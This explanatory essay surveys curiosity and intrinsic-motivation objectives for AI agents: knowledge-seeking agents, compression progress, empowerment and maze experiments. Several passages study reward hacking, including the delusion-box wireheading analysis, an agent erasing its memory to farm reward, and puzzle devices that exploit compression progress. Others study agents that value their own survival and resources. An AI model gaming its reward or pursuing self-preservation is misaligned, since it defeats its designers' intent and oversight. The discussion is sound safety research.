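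Gains lasted longer when the model trained on a small set of problems. He and colleagues avoided collapse this way even when the model's majority answers were all wrong at the start. They also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. This is probably because greater confidence helps wherever the model already leans toward the right answer. The method is therefore useful for briefly adapting a model to a particular set of problems, but it is a poor basis for learning that never stops.

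### What an outside check can and cannot replace

A Python interpreter can correct a model that is confidently wrong, unlike a signal based on the model's own confidence. He and colleagues expect such outside checks to support longer training, because a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. Their evidence for this is preliminary, but the reasoning is sound where such a checker exists. The checker is still a specified standard of success, even if people no longer write the individual problems.

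A checker also doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. Python checks the output of a useful sorting program and a pointless program in the same way. In Absolute Zero, the reward for difficulty and the model's training on human code influence which programs the model proposes, but neither guarantees that people will care about the answers.

Many tasks have no ready-made checker. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, had language-model agents write their own checks for office work, such as recalculating a completion rate from a spreadsheet before accepting a report. They used the checks to revise the agents' work and choose between versions, without retraining the model. On one set of 50 office tasks, the share that agents passed in all three runs rose from 45% to 54%. The agents could write these checks because somebody had asked for a particular report and supplied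 the files. An agent on the island had no such request, so although it could check whether its tower was standing, it could not check whether anyone wanted one.

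## An agent whose only goal is knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical ideal with unlimited computing power, and its only goal is to learn which world it is in. It has neither the human writing that gave the agents on the island many of their interests nor the Python that Absolute Zero relied on to define a correct answer. Orseau (2011) proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* because a reinforcement learner needs a "teacher" to define its tasks through rewards, and so cannot be fully autonomous.

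Nobody could build this agent, but it is a good test of curiosity as a final objective because it doesn't have the weak predictors, limited training and tendency to forget that earlier agents had. If the objective still has problems without those handicaps, better engineering will not remove them.

### From possible worlds to a plan

Orseau started from AIXI, an ideal reward-maximizing agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, and changed what it maximizes. The resulting agent has four parts.

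1. **A prior.** The agent has a list of possible worlds. Each world ν is a program that takes in actions and returns observations, sometimes at random. The agent gives each one a starting weight w(ν), commonly 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. A world with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.
2. **Updating.** The agent's probability for an observation e is the weighted average over all worlds, ξ(e) = Σ w(ν)ν(e). After seeing e, it changes each weight to w(ν | e) = w(ν)ν(e)/ξ(e), so worlds that predicted e well gain weight.
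3. **A utility.** AIXI reads a reward from its observations. The knowledge-seeking agent instead computes a number that depends only on its beliefs and what it has observed.
4. **Planning.** The agent works through every possible course of events up to some horizon, weights them by ξ, and takes the action with the highest expected total. It will therefore walk down a dull corridor to reach an informative room.

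The utility has two main versions:

surprise: u = −log₂ ξ(e)

information gain: u = Σ w(ν | e) log₂ [ w(ν | e) / w(ν) ]

Orseau's original agent sought surprise. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists two forms of the agent, one using the logarithm above and one using −ξ(e). Both favor observations the agent thought improbable.

Surprise is a good measure of learning if nothing in the world happens by chance. Any observation is then either certain or impossible in each possible world. Suppose an observation rules out worlds to which the agent had assigned a total probability of 3/4. The agent had given that observation a probability of 1/4, so the surprise is 2 bits. The probability of each remaining world quadruples, so the information gain is also 2 bits.

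This link does not hold when the environment is stochastic, so Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined a second agent that maximizes information gain in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces the measure to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

### Two levers

Suppose a room has two levers. Lever A flips a fair coin and shows the result. Lever B shows the position of a hidden switch, which never moves and is equally likely to be up or down. The agent knows all this, so it gives the two possible worlds, "up" and "down", a weight of 1/2 each.

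If the agent pulls A and sees heads, the surprise is 1 bit, because ξ(heads) = 1/2. But heads had the same probability in both worlds, so the weight of "up" stays at (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/2 and the information gain is zero.

If the agent pulls B and sees that the switch is up, the surprise is again 1 bit. This time the weight of "up" rises from 1/2 to 1 and the weight of "down" falls to 0, so the information gain is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit.

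| Action | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any pull of A | 1 bit | 0 |
| First pull of B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Later pulls of B | 0 | 0 |

A surprise-seeker planning ten pulls can expect 10 bits if it pulls A every time, or if it pulls B once and A nine times. A second pull of B would give it one bit less than another pull of A, so it ends up pulling only A, whether or not it ever looks at the switch.

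The information-seeker pulls B once and gains the one bit of information available. Every action is then worth zero, so its programmers' tie-breaking rule determines whether it pulls A, pulls B or does nothing.

The same split holds in general:

expected surprise = expected information gain + average randomness of the possible worlds.

For lever A this is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the first pull of B it is 1 = 1 + 0. A surprise-seeker responds only to the total, so it cannot tell the two parts apart. The noisy TV caused the same problem in the maze.

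In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran small, approximate versions of these agents in a 10 × 10 grid world. When the grid contained a source of random observations, both kinds of surprise-seeker got stuck on it, while the information-seeker explored normally. In another test, the information-seeker's model treated the contents of each square as a separate unknown. It visited every reachable square and still had a little to learn after 200 steps.

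Orseau and colleagues also proved that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that an agent like AIXI generally does not. Such an agent learns how good its own policy is, but may never find out what an untried action would do. An information-seeker has a reason to try an action simply because the result is uncertain.

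No ordinary computer can run the ideal agent when its list contains every computable world. Leike and Hutter show that a program can approximate a nearly optimal policy, in the sense that its answers eventually settle on the right ones, but nobody watching the program could tell when that had happened.

### Why the information runs out

The information-seeker ran out of things to learn after one pull because it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. A richer prior postpones this, but often cannot prevent it. The entropy of the agent's beliefs,

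Ent(w) = Σ w(ν) log₂ (1/w(ν)),

measures how uncertain it is about which world it is in. The expected information gain from an observation equals the expected fall in this entropy. Since entropy cannot go below zero, the gains over the agent's whole life have a limit:

expected total information gain ≤ Ent(w).

With 1,024 equally likely worlds, the agent can expect to gain at most 10 bits of information in total. However long it runs, it can expect no more than 1,000 steps with an expected gain of at least 0.01 bits each.

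Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use this limit in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their agent, Inq, maximizes a specified reward but sometimes goes on "expeditions" planned for information gain. The less it expects to learn from an expedition, the less likely it is to go. The researchers gave long programs slightly less weight than usual, 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) before rescaling, which makes the prior's entropy finite. They could then prove that exploration fades away and that Inq's expected future reward approaches the best still available to it in any computable world, provided that it doesn't keep looking further ahead.

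Inq benefits when there is no information left to gain, because it can then concentrate on its reward. A pure knowledge-seeker has no other objective to pursue.

### Whether an open-ended world escapes the limit

An open-ended agent would presumably live in a world that keeps changing, but it could still run out of things to learn. The limit applies to uncertainty about the world's rules, and a few rules can produce endless variety. Cohen and colleagues' result covers worlds that never return to an earlier state, such as a chatbot's conversation with a person. Similarly, the digits of π never settle into a cycle, but a short program generates them all, so the ideal agent learns nothing from reading more digits once it has identified that program.

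Variety that comes from chance is harder to classify. In an endless landscape, for example, the height of each hill might be random. If the agent's list of worlds includes "a random process with this average sets the heights", the agent only needs to learn about the process. After that, a new hill is as uninformative as the millionth throw of a die, and the agent could pass an unexplored mountain range with no reason to examine it.

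Its designers could instead treat every complete map of the landscape as a separate world. Each hill the agent saw would then rule out some maps, and the agent would never run out of information. But by the same reasoning, every complete sequence of coin flips could count as a separate world. Each flip would then rule out some sequences, and lever A would become as attractive to the agent as the mountains. To avoid this, the designers could count only facts that help to predict later observations, which would include the position of a hill but exclude the result of a coin flip. That may be sensible, but the designers would then be deciding what is worth knowing, which can't be derived from the agent's formula.

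An agent can keep learning about some quantities forever, but at a falling rate. If it is estimating the exact bias of a coin, which could be any value between 0 and 1, it gains about half a bit each time it doubles the number of flips. After the first million flips, it needs another million to gain the next half bit.

The usual weights, 2^(−K(ν)), have infinite entropy, so the limit above does not cap the total. A different limit still applies in each world. If the true world's shortest program has 1,000 bits, its starting weight is 2^(−1000), and the agent can expect at most 1,000 bits more surprise over its lifetime than an observer who knew the program from the start, which limits how many bad predictions its ignorance can cause.

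In practice, an agent could take a long time to run out of things to learn. A billion bits of uncertainty, resolved at one bit per second, would last nearly 32 years. Real agents also have limited computing power, so they can know the rules of a world without knowing what follows from them. Someone who has just read the rules of chess still has a great deal to learn by playing, though the ideal agent would not. The limit is therefore a weak objection to using curiosity for a long project, but a stronger one to the idea that a desire for knowledge keeps an agent active indefinitely in any world, however its designers describe that world.

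### Traps and the value of staying alive

A trap is a state an agent cannot return from, such as its own destruction. Orseau and colleagues report that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to traps, even though no one added a penalty for them.

Orseau explained the reason in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). An agent that only wanted to predict its future correctly might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because its predictions there would be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent sees no value in the trap, because it would learn nothing from observations it can already predict.

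This caution depends on how much the agent still has to learn elsewhere. Suppose a building holds 10 bits of information and a pit in the basement holds 1 bit, which the agent would discover as it fell. If it jumped first, it would learn 1 bit and miss the other 10, whereas exploring the building first would let it learn all 11. An agent with enough time will therefore avoid the pit until it has learned everything it can from the building, and then jump, because survival has value in this theory only as a means of learning more.

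The agent must also foresee a trap to avoid it. It can avoid a pit it suspects is there, but thorough exploration includes trying things whose dangers it has no way to anticipate.

### The delusion box

A robot rewarded for a clean floor could tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which ideal agents would do something similar. They placed an imaginary "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and a program for the box, which turns the true observation into the one the agent receives. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

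| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations it thought improbable | Does not use it consistently |

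Let P be the reinforcement learner's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it can earn honestly. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box is real. Acting honestly is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). It needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if r̄ is 0.5, and about 91% sure if r̄ is 0.9.

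A goal-seeking agent can be easier to tempt. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world but the box could fake success with three false observations, even a 1% chance that the box exists is enough to make the agent try it.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by using the box to write its own observations because, as Orseau told Muehlhauser, it already knows what they would be.

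This result rests on several assumptions. The agents have already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires, and nothing in the outside world can read the box's program. In this part of the paper, the agents are also immortal, so they risk nothing by blinding themselves. (When Ring and Orseau drop that assumption, they argue that the knowledge-seeker would also try to survive, which bears on what it might do to secure resources.)

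Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that plans with full knowledge of the true world, although its utility still depends on the original prior. They expect the version that must learn about the world to behave similarly, but do not prove it.

The argument also concerns a surprise-seeker. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it depends on the box's program being unable to generate random observations. If the box could toss coins, the agent could use it to feed itself random observations like those from lever A. Orseau conceded in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could fairly call this self-delusion.

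The case is stronger for the 2013 agent. The box's output depends on the outside world only through the observation that went in, whatever the box does to it. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that the output cannot carry more information about the world than the original observation. Random noise from the box can only hide information. An information-seeker therefore never does better with a false picture than with the true one, though it may be indifferent between them once it has nothing left to learn.

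That reasoning assumes that the agent keeps a perfect record of its past. Suppose a real agent added up its information gain at every step and could erase its own notes. It could pull lever B, delete the result, and pull B again for another bit. Designers could block this trick by comparing the agent's final beliefs with its original ones, since relearning a fact would then add nothing to the measured gain. Outside tampering would still be a problem, and Orseau acknowledged that an agent would generally have difficulty detecting changes to its memory.

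### Accurate beliefs and useful goals

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because only it behaves as designed. By this they mean that it pursues its utility in the real world instead of through the delusion box. An agent could do so and still produce results people dislike.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the reward a human "principal" gives separately from the reward the agent sees. The principal bases the reward on the state of the world, but the agent's self-delusion may change it before the agent sees it. In the paper's example, a chess judge gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an agent that tampers with its sensor sees a 1 whatever happens.

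An information-seeker in this position has no reason to tamper. It would play, watch the judge, and form an accurate belief about which results the judge prefers, but it would have no desire to bring those results about. It would value winning and losing equally, so after a hundred wins and no losses, it might lose the next game on purpose to see whether the judge really gives −1.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that a knowledge-seeker avoids delusion only because its utility is so specialized, whereas people want agents that carry out their intentions. Hibbard proposes having the agent learn a model of the world, then defining its utility in terms of things in that model. In Hibbard's example, an owner whose two dogs are resting out of sight in the kitchen cares how they are and uses a mental model to judge this, so a film of happy dogs would be no substitute.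 An agent built this way would have a reason to keep its model of the dogs accurate.

If Hibbard's approach works, resistance to self-deception is not a special advantage of curiosity. Orseau had suggested that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. Hibbard shows otherwise in only two simple examples, and his approach depends on the agent recognizing the right things in its model. Designers have to describe these things in advance, such as people, their health or the dogs. Hibbard accepts that this cannot work in an arbitrary environment.

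The knowledge-seeking agent needs no such description, but its utility, like any curiosity reward, cannot favor a world in which the dogs are well. Recent theory has moved toward letting designers choose the utility function. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a broad class of utility functions that includes those of Orseau's surprise-seekers as special cases, partly because making AI systems safe may require a utility function that users can specify.

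## Whether one inner drive could suit every environment

A universal objective is a single objective meant to suit an agent in any environment. If curiosity or some other inner drive could serve as one, designers would not have to choose a utility function for each agent they build. The case for a universal objective has three premises.

1. Nature gives animals no list of tasks, yet they learn to cope with new situations.
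2. An agent can compute an inner drive anywhere, because the formula uses only what the agent observes.
3. General knowledge and skill are useful for almost any purpose that comes up later.

All three are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### What evolution put into the drives

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new ones. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned to associate exploring with food. Curiosity therefore seems to be innate, rather than learned because it leads to food.

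Evolution did the building, though, and it kept the drives that helped animals reproduce. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and the 2010 paper turn this into a definition. An agent A learns during its life from a reward function r. A separate fitness function F scores its whole life, h, from outside. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments in which the agent might live:

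r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the life of agent A, using reward r, in an environment drawn from a distribution P.

One experiment shows how something like play can arise from this formula. The world is a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of its corners, and fitness is the number of meals the agent eats. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats on the step right after opening the box. Which two corners hold the boxes varies from one life to the next, so there are six possible worlds.

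The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from during that time. The best reward function gave the agent a reward of −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step and −0.01 for a step on which a box was opening. This difference made the agent open the empty boxes, so it had already learned the way to both boxes when the food arrived.

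The agent then ran back and forth between the two boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close and refill, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. Agents given the best reward based only on meals mostly waited beside one box.

The 0.04 reflects the fact that boxes are worth opening in these six worlds, even though it looks like curiosity. If the boxes had held poison, the same reward would have lowered the agent's fitness, and the search would have picked a different one. Even with food in the boxes, more play was not always better. Some reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time, but the agents using them didn't stop to eat.

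The evidence from animals supports curiosity as one drive among several, adjusted to the places where their ancestors lived. A defender of the universal drive could argue that evolution must have found something close to universal, since animals have lived in so many kinds of places, but those animals also have hunger, pain and fear. Singh and colleagues note that exploration helps survival when it is suitably cautious.

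Curiosity may not be the best description of what drives a particular animal. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly on 20 intrinsic rewards and compared it with recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark. DIAYN, the skill-learning method that rewards an agent for behaving in distinguishable ways, matched the real flies best. The simulated fly trained with DIAYN reproduced much of the variation between individual flies, and its internal activity, like theirs, predicted a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. The study covers one species and one kind of behavior, and the simulated fly started with seven ready-made movements, so it doesn't show that DIAYN would suit other animals or machines.

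### Three drives in three rooms

The second premise says that an agent can compute an inner drive anywhere. That is true of many drives, and they recommend different behavior.

Schmidhuber's candidate is compression progress, the subject of *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and earns reward for finding a shorter way to describe it:

r = bits needed with the old description method − bits needed with the new one.

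Suppose a lamp has changed 1,000 times and the agent has stored each reading as one bit. If the agent then notices that the lamp alternates, it can store "on, off, 500 times" in perhaps 40 bits, and its reward is the 960 bits saved. Schmidhuber compares this to the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children fit new experiences into old schemas and revise the schemas when the experiences don't fit.

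The second candidate is empowerment, the reward for having many outcomes within reach. The third is surprise minimization, the opposite of surprise-seeking. The agent earns more for observations its model considered likely, with reward r = ln p(observation). The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that living things behave roughly this way, because they are rarely found in states that would kill them, such as out of water for a fish.

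Suppose a robot can choose among three rooms. The first is dark and silent, and the robot can't observe any effect of its actions there. The second is a workshop of unfamiliar machines, some of which could crush it. In the third, lights flash at random regardless of what the robot does.

| Drive | Dark room | Workshop | Flashing room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | Leaves almost at once | Tries out the machines | Leaves after finding no pattern |
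| Empowerment | Leaves | Stays near controls it understands | Leaves |
| Surprise minimization | Stays | Keeps out | Leaves |

The three drives agree only about the flashing room, and a robot rewarded for prediction error would stay even there.

Critics of surprise minimization call its behavior in the first room the dark-room problem. If animals want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark corner and stay there, but they don't. The flies on the ball, for example, kept walking in the dark. Friston replies that surprise depends on what a creature expects. A creature that has evolved to expect food, movement and company will find an empty dark room very surprising and will leave.

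The reply works for animals because evolution supplied their expectations, but somebody has to supply a robot's. A robot that starts in the dark room and forms its expectations only from experience will learn to expect darkness. Designers could instead fix the expectations in advance, for instance by giving a clean floor a probability of 0.99 and a dirty floor 0.01. But they would then be specifying a reward for cleaning, because the robot would receive a reward of ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01 for a clean floor and ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 for a dirty one.

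An experiment in *From Curiosity to Competence* shows a similar conflict between curiosity and empowerment. The agent starts in a corner of a grid containing lava, which ends the episode, and ice, which makes it slide unpredictably. To leave the corner, it has to pass through a gap between walls and lava. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain, again the most thorough explorer, often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. An agent rewarded for empowerment never died because it stayed in its starting place.

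Preferring the first agent to the second means valuing discovery more than survival, and neither reward formula determines whether that priority is right. Choosing a drive is therefore a way of specifying what the agent should do, although it takes far less work than writing a reward for every task.

### What the formula leaves open

Even after designers agree on a drive, they must decide how to compute it. State novelty needs a rule for when two states count as the same. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) add in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that learning progress depends on what the agent is trying to get better at. They analyze compression progress, which also counts the size of the agent's model.

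Their own paper shows how much compression progress depends on assumptions. An agent only finds out how far it can compress something by trying, so they ask whether past breakthroughs predict future ones. Under two of the three sets of assumptions they study, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves for every extra bit of model complexity the agent has searched without success, falling to about a thousandth after ten bits. An agent choosing between two problems should therefore usually pick the one where it made progress most recently.

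How much progress to expect is another matter. One set of assumptions, the length prior, treats short data as more likely than long data. Another, the algorithmic prior, treats data as likely if a short program could have produced it. Let G be the number of bits by which the agent's best description exceeds the complexity it has searched so far. The algorithmic prior then predicts more future progress than the length prior by a factor of about

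G(G − 1)/4.

If G is 100, the factor is 2,475. A third prior, which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run, predicts almost no further progress. The researchers attribute this partly to the extreme running times in their theory and expect a milder drop in practice. One agent could therefore work on a problem for years while another with the same drive and history gives it up.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a mature agent to learn different assumptions for different material, so that it would expect more from a mathematical proof than from noise. Designers would then have less to decide, but the agent still needs some initial assumptions to start learning.

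### A machine that makes puzzles

A single drive for every environment would still be worthwhile if an agent that pursued it as far as possible did things that people like. Schmidhuber argued at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, that compression progress met this standard, and gave science and art as examples of what it would encourage. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* recounts a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher in the audience. He suggested that an agent could make more compression progress by building devices that encrypt a very regular stream of 1s and 0s with a random secret key and then reveal the key.

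Suppose the stream is a million zeros and the key is 256 bits long. The encrypted stream looks like a million coin flips, so the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Once the device shows the key, the agent can replace the record with "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits. It earns nearly a million bits of compression progress and learns nothing of use to anyone. The device then picks a new key. (The device has to generate the key itself, because an agent that already knew the key could compress the stream from the start.)

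*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes a version by Steve Rayhawk in which a program expands a hidden seed of n random bits into 2n bits that look random. Revealing the seed saves about n bits, so a longer seed earns a larger reward.

The trick fails for an agent with unlimited computing power that ignores how long its programs take to run. Such an agent could describe the sequence as "try every seed until one fits", so it would gain nothing from being shown the right one. If the agent adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of running time, being shown an n-bit seed is worth only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a seed of a million bits. But Schmidhuber meant compression progress for agents with limited computing power. Trying every 256-bit seed would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so a real agent would have to wait to be shown the seed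 and would then collect the full reward.

The agent wouldn't have to think of the trick in advance, either. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a world in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn. An agent that has opened a few red boxes can learn to look for more, because its reward was high each time. In the same way, an agent that came across a puzzle device could learn to keep using it.

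Arbital calls this kind of problem an unforeseen maximum. Designers choose a goal because the highest-scoring options they can think of are good, but an option they didn't think of scores even higher. The objection matters little for a small robot that couldn't build or find such a device. It matters more for a capable agent that keeps pursuing its objective after deployment, which is the kind of agent people propose a universal objective for.

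Looks suggests weighting the data so that the agent gets credit for progress on books or human faces but not on pseudorandom sequences. This would probably stop the agent from making pseudorandom puzzles. But someone would have to list what is worth understanding, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment would encounter things that weren't on the list.

### Six drives in five kinds of maze

Much of the argument so far has used imagined agents or single experiments. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically whether the best drive depends on the environment. They generated 100-state mazes, each with four rooms joined by corridors, and gave some rooms special properties. A "sink" room had many one-way connections leading in, so it was easy to enter by accident. A "source" room had many leading out. In a "stochastic" room, actions sometimes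 had random results.

The agents had perfect memory and planned with a model they built as they went. The researchers scored them on how many states they found, how accurate their model was, and how evenly they spread their visits.

The ranking of the drives depended on both the maze and how the agents were scored. In mazes with a sink, novelty-seeking agents found new states fastest, while agents seeking surprise or information gain kept testing untried actions that dropped them into the sink. In mazes with a source, testing every action gave the agents seeking surprise or information gain more accurate models.

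Changing only the layout of the states could reverse the ranking of the drives. Novelty was among the best drives when the states formed a straight line, but in a branching tree it was among the worst for finding states and for building a model, because an agent that heads for new places can miss the branches beside its path.

Empowerment did badly in all the mazes, mostly because the agent began by assuming that an untried action was equally likely to lead to any state. Unexplored places therefore seemed to offer no control, and the agent stayed where it was. Gruaz and colleagues point out that most work on empowerment assumes the agent already knows how its environment behaves. Their result shows that this simple version explores poorly, but empowerment may still be useful for other purposes.

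Agents with different drives also behaved differently after they had learned everything. The researchers gave each agent a perfect model of a maze with one room of every kind.

| Drive | Behavior with a perfect model |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Visits all parts of the maze about equally |
| Surprise | Spends much of its time in the stochastic room |
| Information gain | Moves at random, with nothing left to learn |
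| Empowerment | Spends most of its time in the source room |

This hardly matters for an agent that only has to explore, because somebody will give it a task or switch it off. But if the drive is the agent's final objective, the table describes how it will behave for as long as it runs.

### Whether general skill serves any purpose

The best evidence for a universal drive comes from the same study. An agent rewarded equally for novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures in 135 more kinds of maze. The researchers then hid a specified reward in the mazes and timed how long agents took to reach it.

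| When the reward appeared | Best single drive |
|---|---|
| At the start, in an unknown place | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, with its location announced | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, with no announcement | Novelty |

A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty did nearly as well as the best single drive in all three cases. This supports the third premise because one fixed mixture prepared agents for rewards that appeared in different ways.

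The maze study supports the premise only for tasks in which the agent has to reach a place, and exploration helps with that almost by definition. "Close to the best" means close to the best of only the six drives tested, since the researchers set the top drive's score to 0 and the bottom one's to 1 in each type of maze. The mazes also contained nothing that could destroy the agent or that the agent could break. The ordinary passages ran in both directions, so it could always find its way back.

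No drive has been as consistent outside such mazes. When Keller and colleagues compared 24 objectives, the one that best prepared an agent for later tasks changed with the setting. An agent with limited memory may also keep the wrong skills, as in the example of the household robot and its cups.

### Combining drives that fail in different ways

If no single drive works everywhere, a mixture might, provided its parts fail in different circumstances. In the lava and ice grid, an agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid but avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control where it slid. It discovered more states per death than agents with either reward alone. The benefit was smaller for an agent that had to learn its own representation of the grid from images.

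Belikov sets out a program of experiments on such mixtures. One weakness of DIAYN is that an agent can make its skills distinguishable without going far. If it starts at the center of a disk, it can take a short step in a different direction for each skill and stop. A novelty reward would push it outward, so an agent trained on both rewards should cover more of the disk.

Many drives share some failures, so mixing them may not help. Belikov calls one of these failures "camping on a toy". An agent rewarded for empowerment gets log₂ 8 = 3 bits at every step from a switch with eight settings, and may never leave it. An agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world can get stuck on a fair die. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's reward will solve this, and proposes changing the environment instead, since hunger eventually makes even devoted players leave a video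 game.

In the proposed test, simulated predators have a store of energy e, which changes at every step:

new e = old e − cost of the action + food,

within fixed limits. As energy runs low, the predator's movements become weaker and less accurate. Food earns no reward. But a predator too weak to choose the switch's setting reliably gets less than 3 bits from it, so it has a reason to hunt before returning to its toy. Belikov would add noisy TVs and prey that try to escape, and would compare these predators with others whose movements don't depend on energy. That comparison is needed because a predator might chase prey simply because moving things are interesting.

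Belikov has published the plan but no results, and expects some failures. Two predators that can exchange messages might reward each other with meaningless chatter, since each can reliably affect what the other sends. Agents might also divide up the territory so that each has a toy to itself.

The plan is to measure average energy, time spent on toys, how much ground the predators cover, how hungry they are when they start hunting, and how quickly they recover. None of these measures appears in the agents' rewards. They are the experimenter's standard of success, and they depend on a judgment that the switch is a toy and the prey is not, which an agent rewarded for empowerment has no basis for making.

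Other studies use different standards. Kutscher and colleagues compared their agents with real flies, Gruaz and colleagues measured exploration and the time taken to find a reward, and Keller and colleagues measured performance on later tasks. A mixture could do well by one standard and badly by another.

The optimal-reward formula gives designers a general way to weight a mixture, by choosing the weights that produce the highest fitness F over the environments in P. They would not have to score each action during the agent's life, and F could be as simple as staying charged and covering ground. But they would have to write down F, and for an open-ended agent they would also need a P that represents environments nobody has foreseen. They could only test the mixture on environments they had thought of. A mixture that kept simulated predators fed and active could pass every test and still lead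 an agent in a living room to break vases, because F did not penalize breaking them.

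## Whether a capable information-seeker would take resources or protect people

A curious household robot might break a few vases, but a more capable agent could do far more damage if learning took a lot of energy, machinery or land. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has argued that curiosity would instead make an advanced AI protect people.

Two claims are easily confused. The first is that an agent with almost any goal will seek information, because information helps it reach the goal. If that is true, designers may not need to add curiosity at all. The second is that if designers make curiosity the agent's objective, it will seek energy, equipment and its own survival, because those help it learn.

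### Why almost any goal makes information useful

Suppose a prize worth 10 is behind one of two doors, with nothing behind the other, and an agent has no idea which door has the prize. A guess is worth 5 on average. If the agent can look first, it will always choose correctly and get 10, so looking is worth up to 5. An agent that wants the prize therefore has a reason to look, even if it doesn't enjoy looking.

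The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let p(e) be the probability that a look shows e, and U(a | e) the average payoff of action a when it does. An agent that chooses without looking can expect

max over a of Σ p(e) U(a | e),

while an agent that looks first can expect

Σ p(e) [max over a of U(a | e)].

An agent that looks before acting can pick the best action for the result it gets, instead of one action to cover every possible result. Choosing after looking therefore has an expected value at least as high as choosing without looking, and higher if some possible result would make the agent switch to a better action.

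A look that points to the correct door only 80% of the time raises the expected payoff from 5 to 8, so it is worth 3. The same look is worth nothing to an agent that is already 95% sure of the left door, because the agent would choose that door whatever the look showed. Even if the look pointed to the other door, the left one would still have an 83% chance of hiding the prize.

Good's theorem assumes that the look is free and harmless and that the agent uses the result correctly. A look that costs 6 isn't worth taking. If looking sets off an alarm, or the agent misreads the result, the agent can end up worse off than if it had guessed. Unlike the theorem, a curiosity reward can also give the agent a reason to learn things that can't affect its choice, such as the color of the wallpaper behind the doors.

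### Exploring without a curiosity reward

Information is worth more when an agent can use it many times. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 on every pull, and a second is equally likely to pay 1 every time or never pay. With one pull left, the agent should choose the first machine, because the second pays only 0.5 on average. With ten pulls left, it should try the second. It expects 0.5 from that pull and 0.8 from each of the other nine, because it can go back to the first machine if the second pays nothing. Its expected total is 7.7, compared with 6 if it uses only the first machine.

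Ordinary training can produce this behavior. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts trained agents purely to maximize reward in slot-machine problems and grid worlds. The agents learned to explore when the environment had a recurring structure, which kept early discoveries useful, and when they could remember those discoveries. If either condition was missing, the exploration disappeared. We would expect this from Good's theorem, because information can't improve an agent's choices if the agent forgets it or never gets to use it. However, the problems were small and much easier to explore than Montezuma's Revenge.

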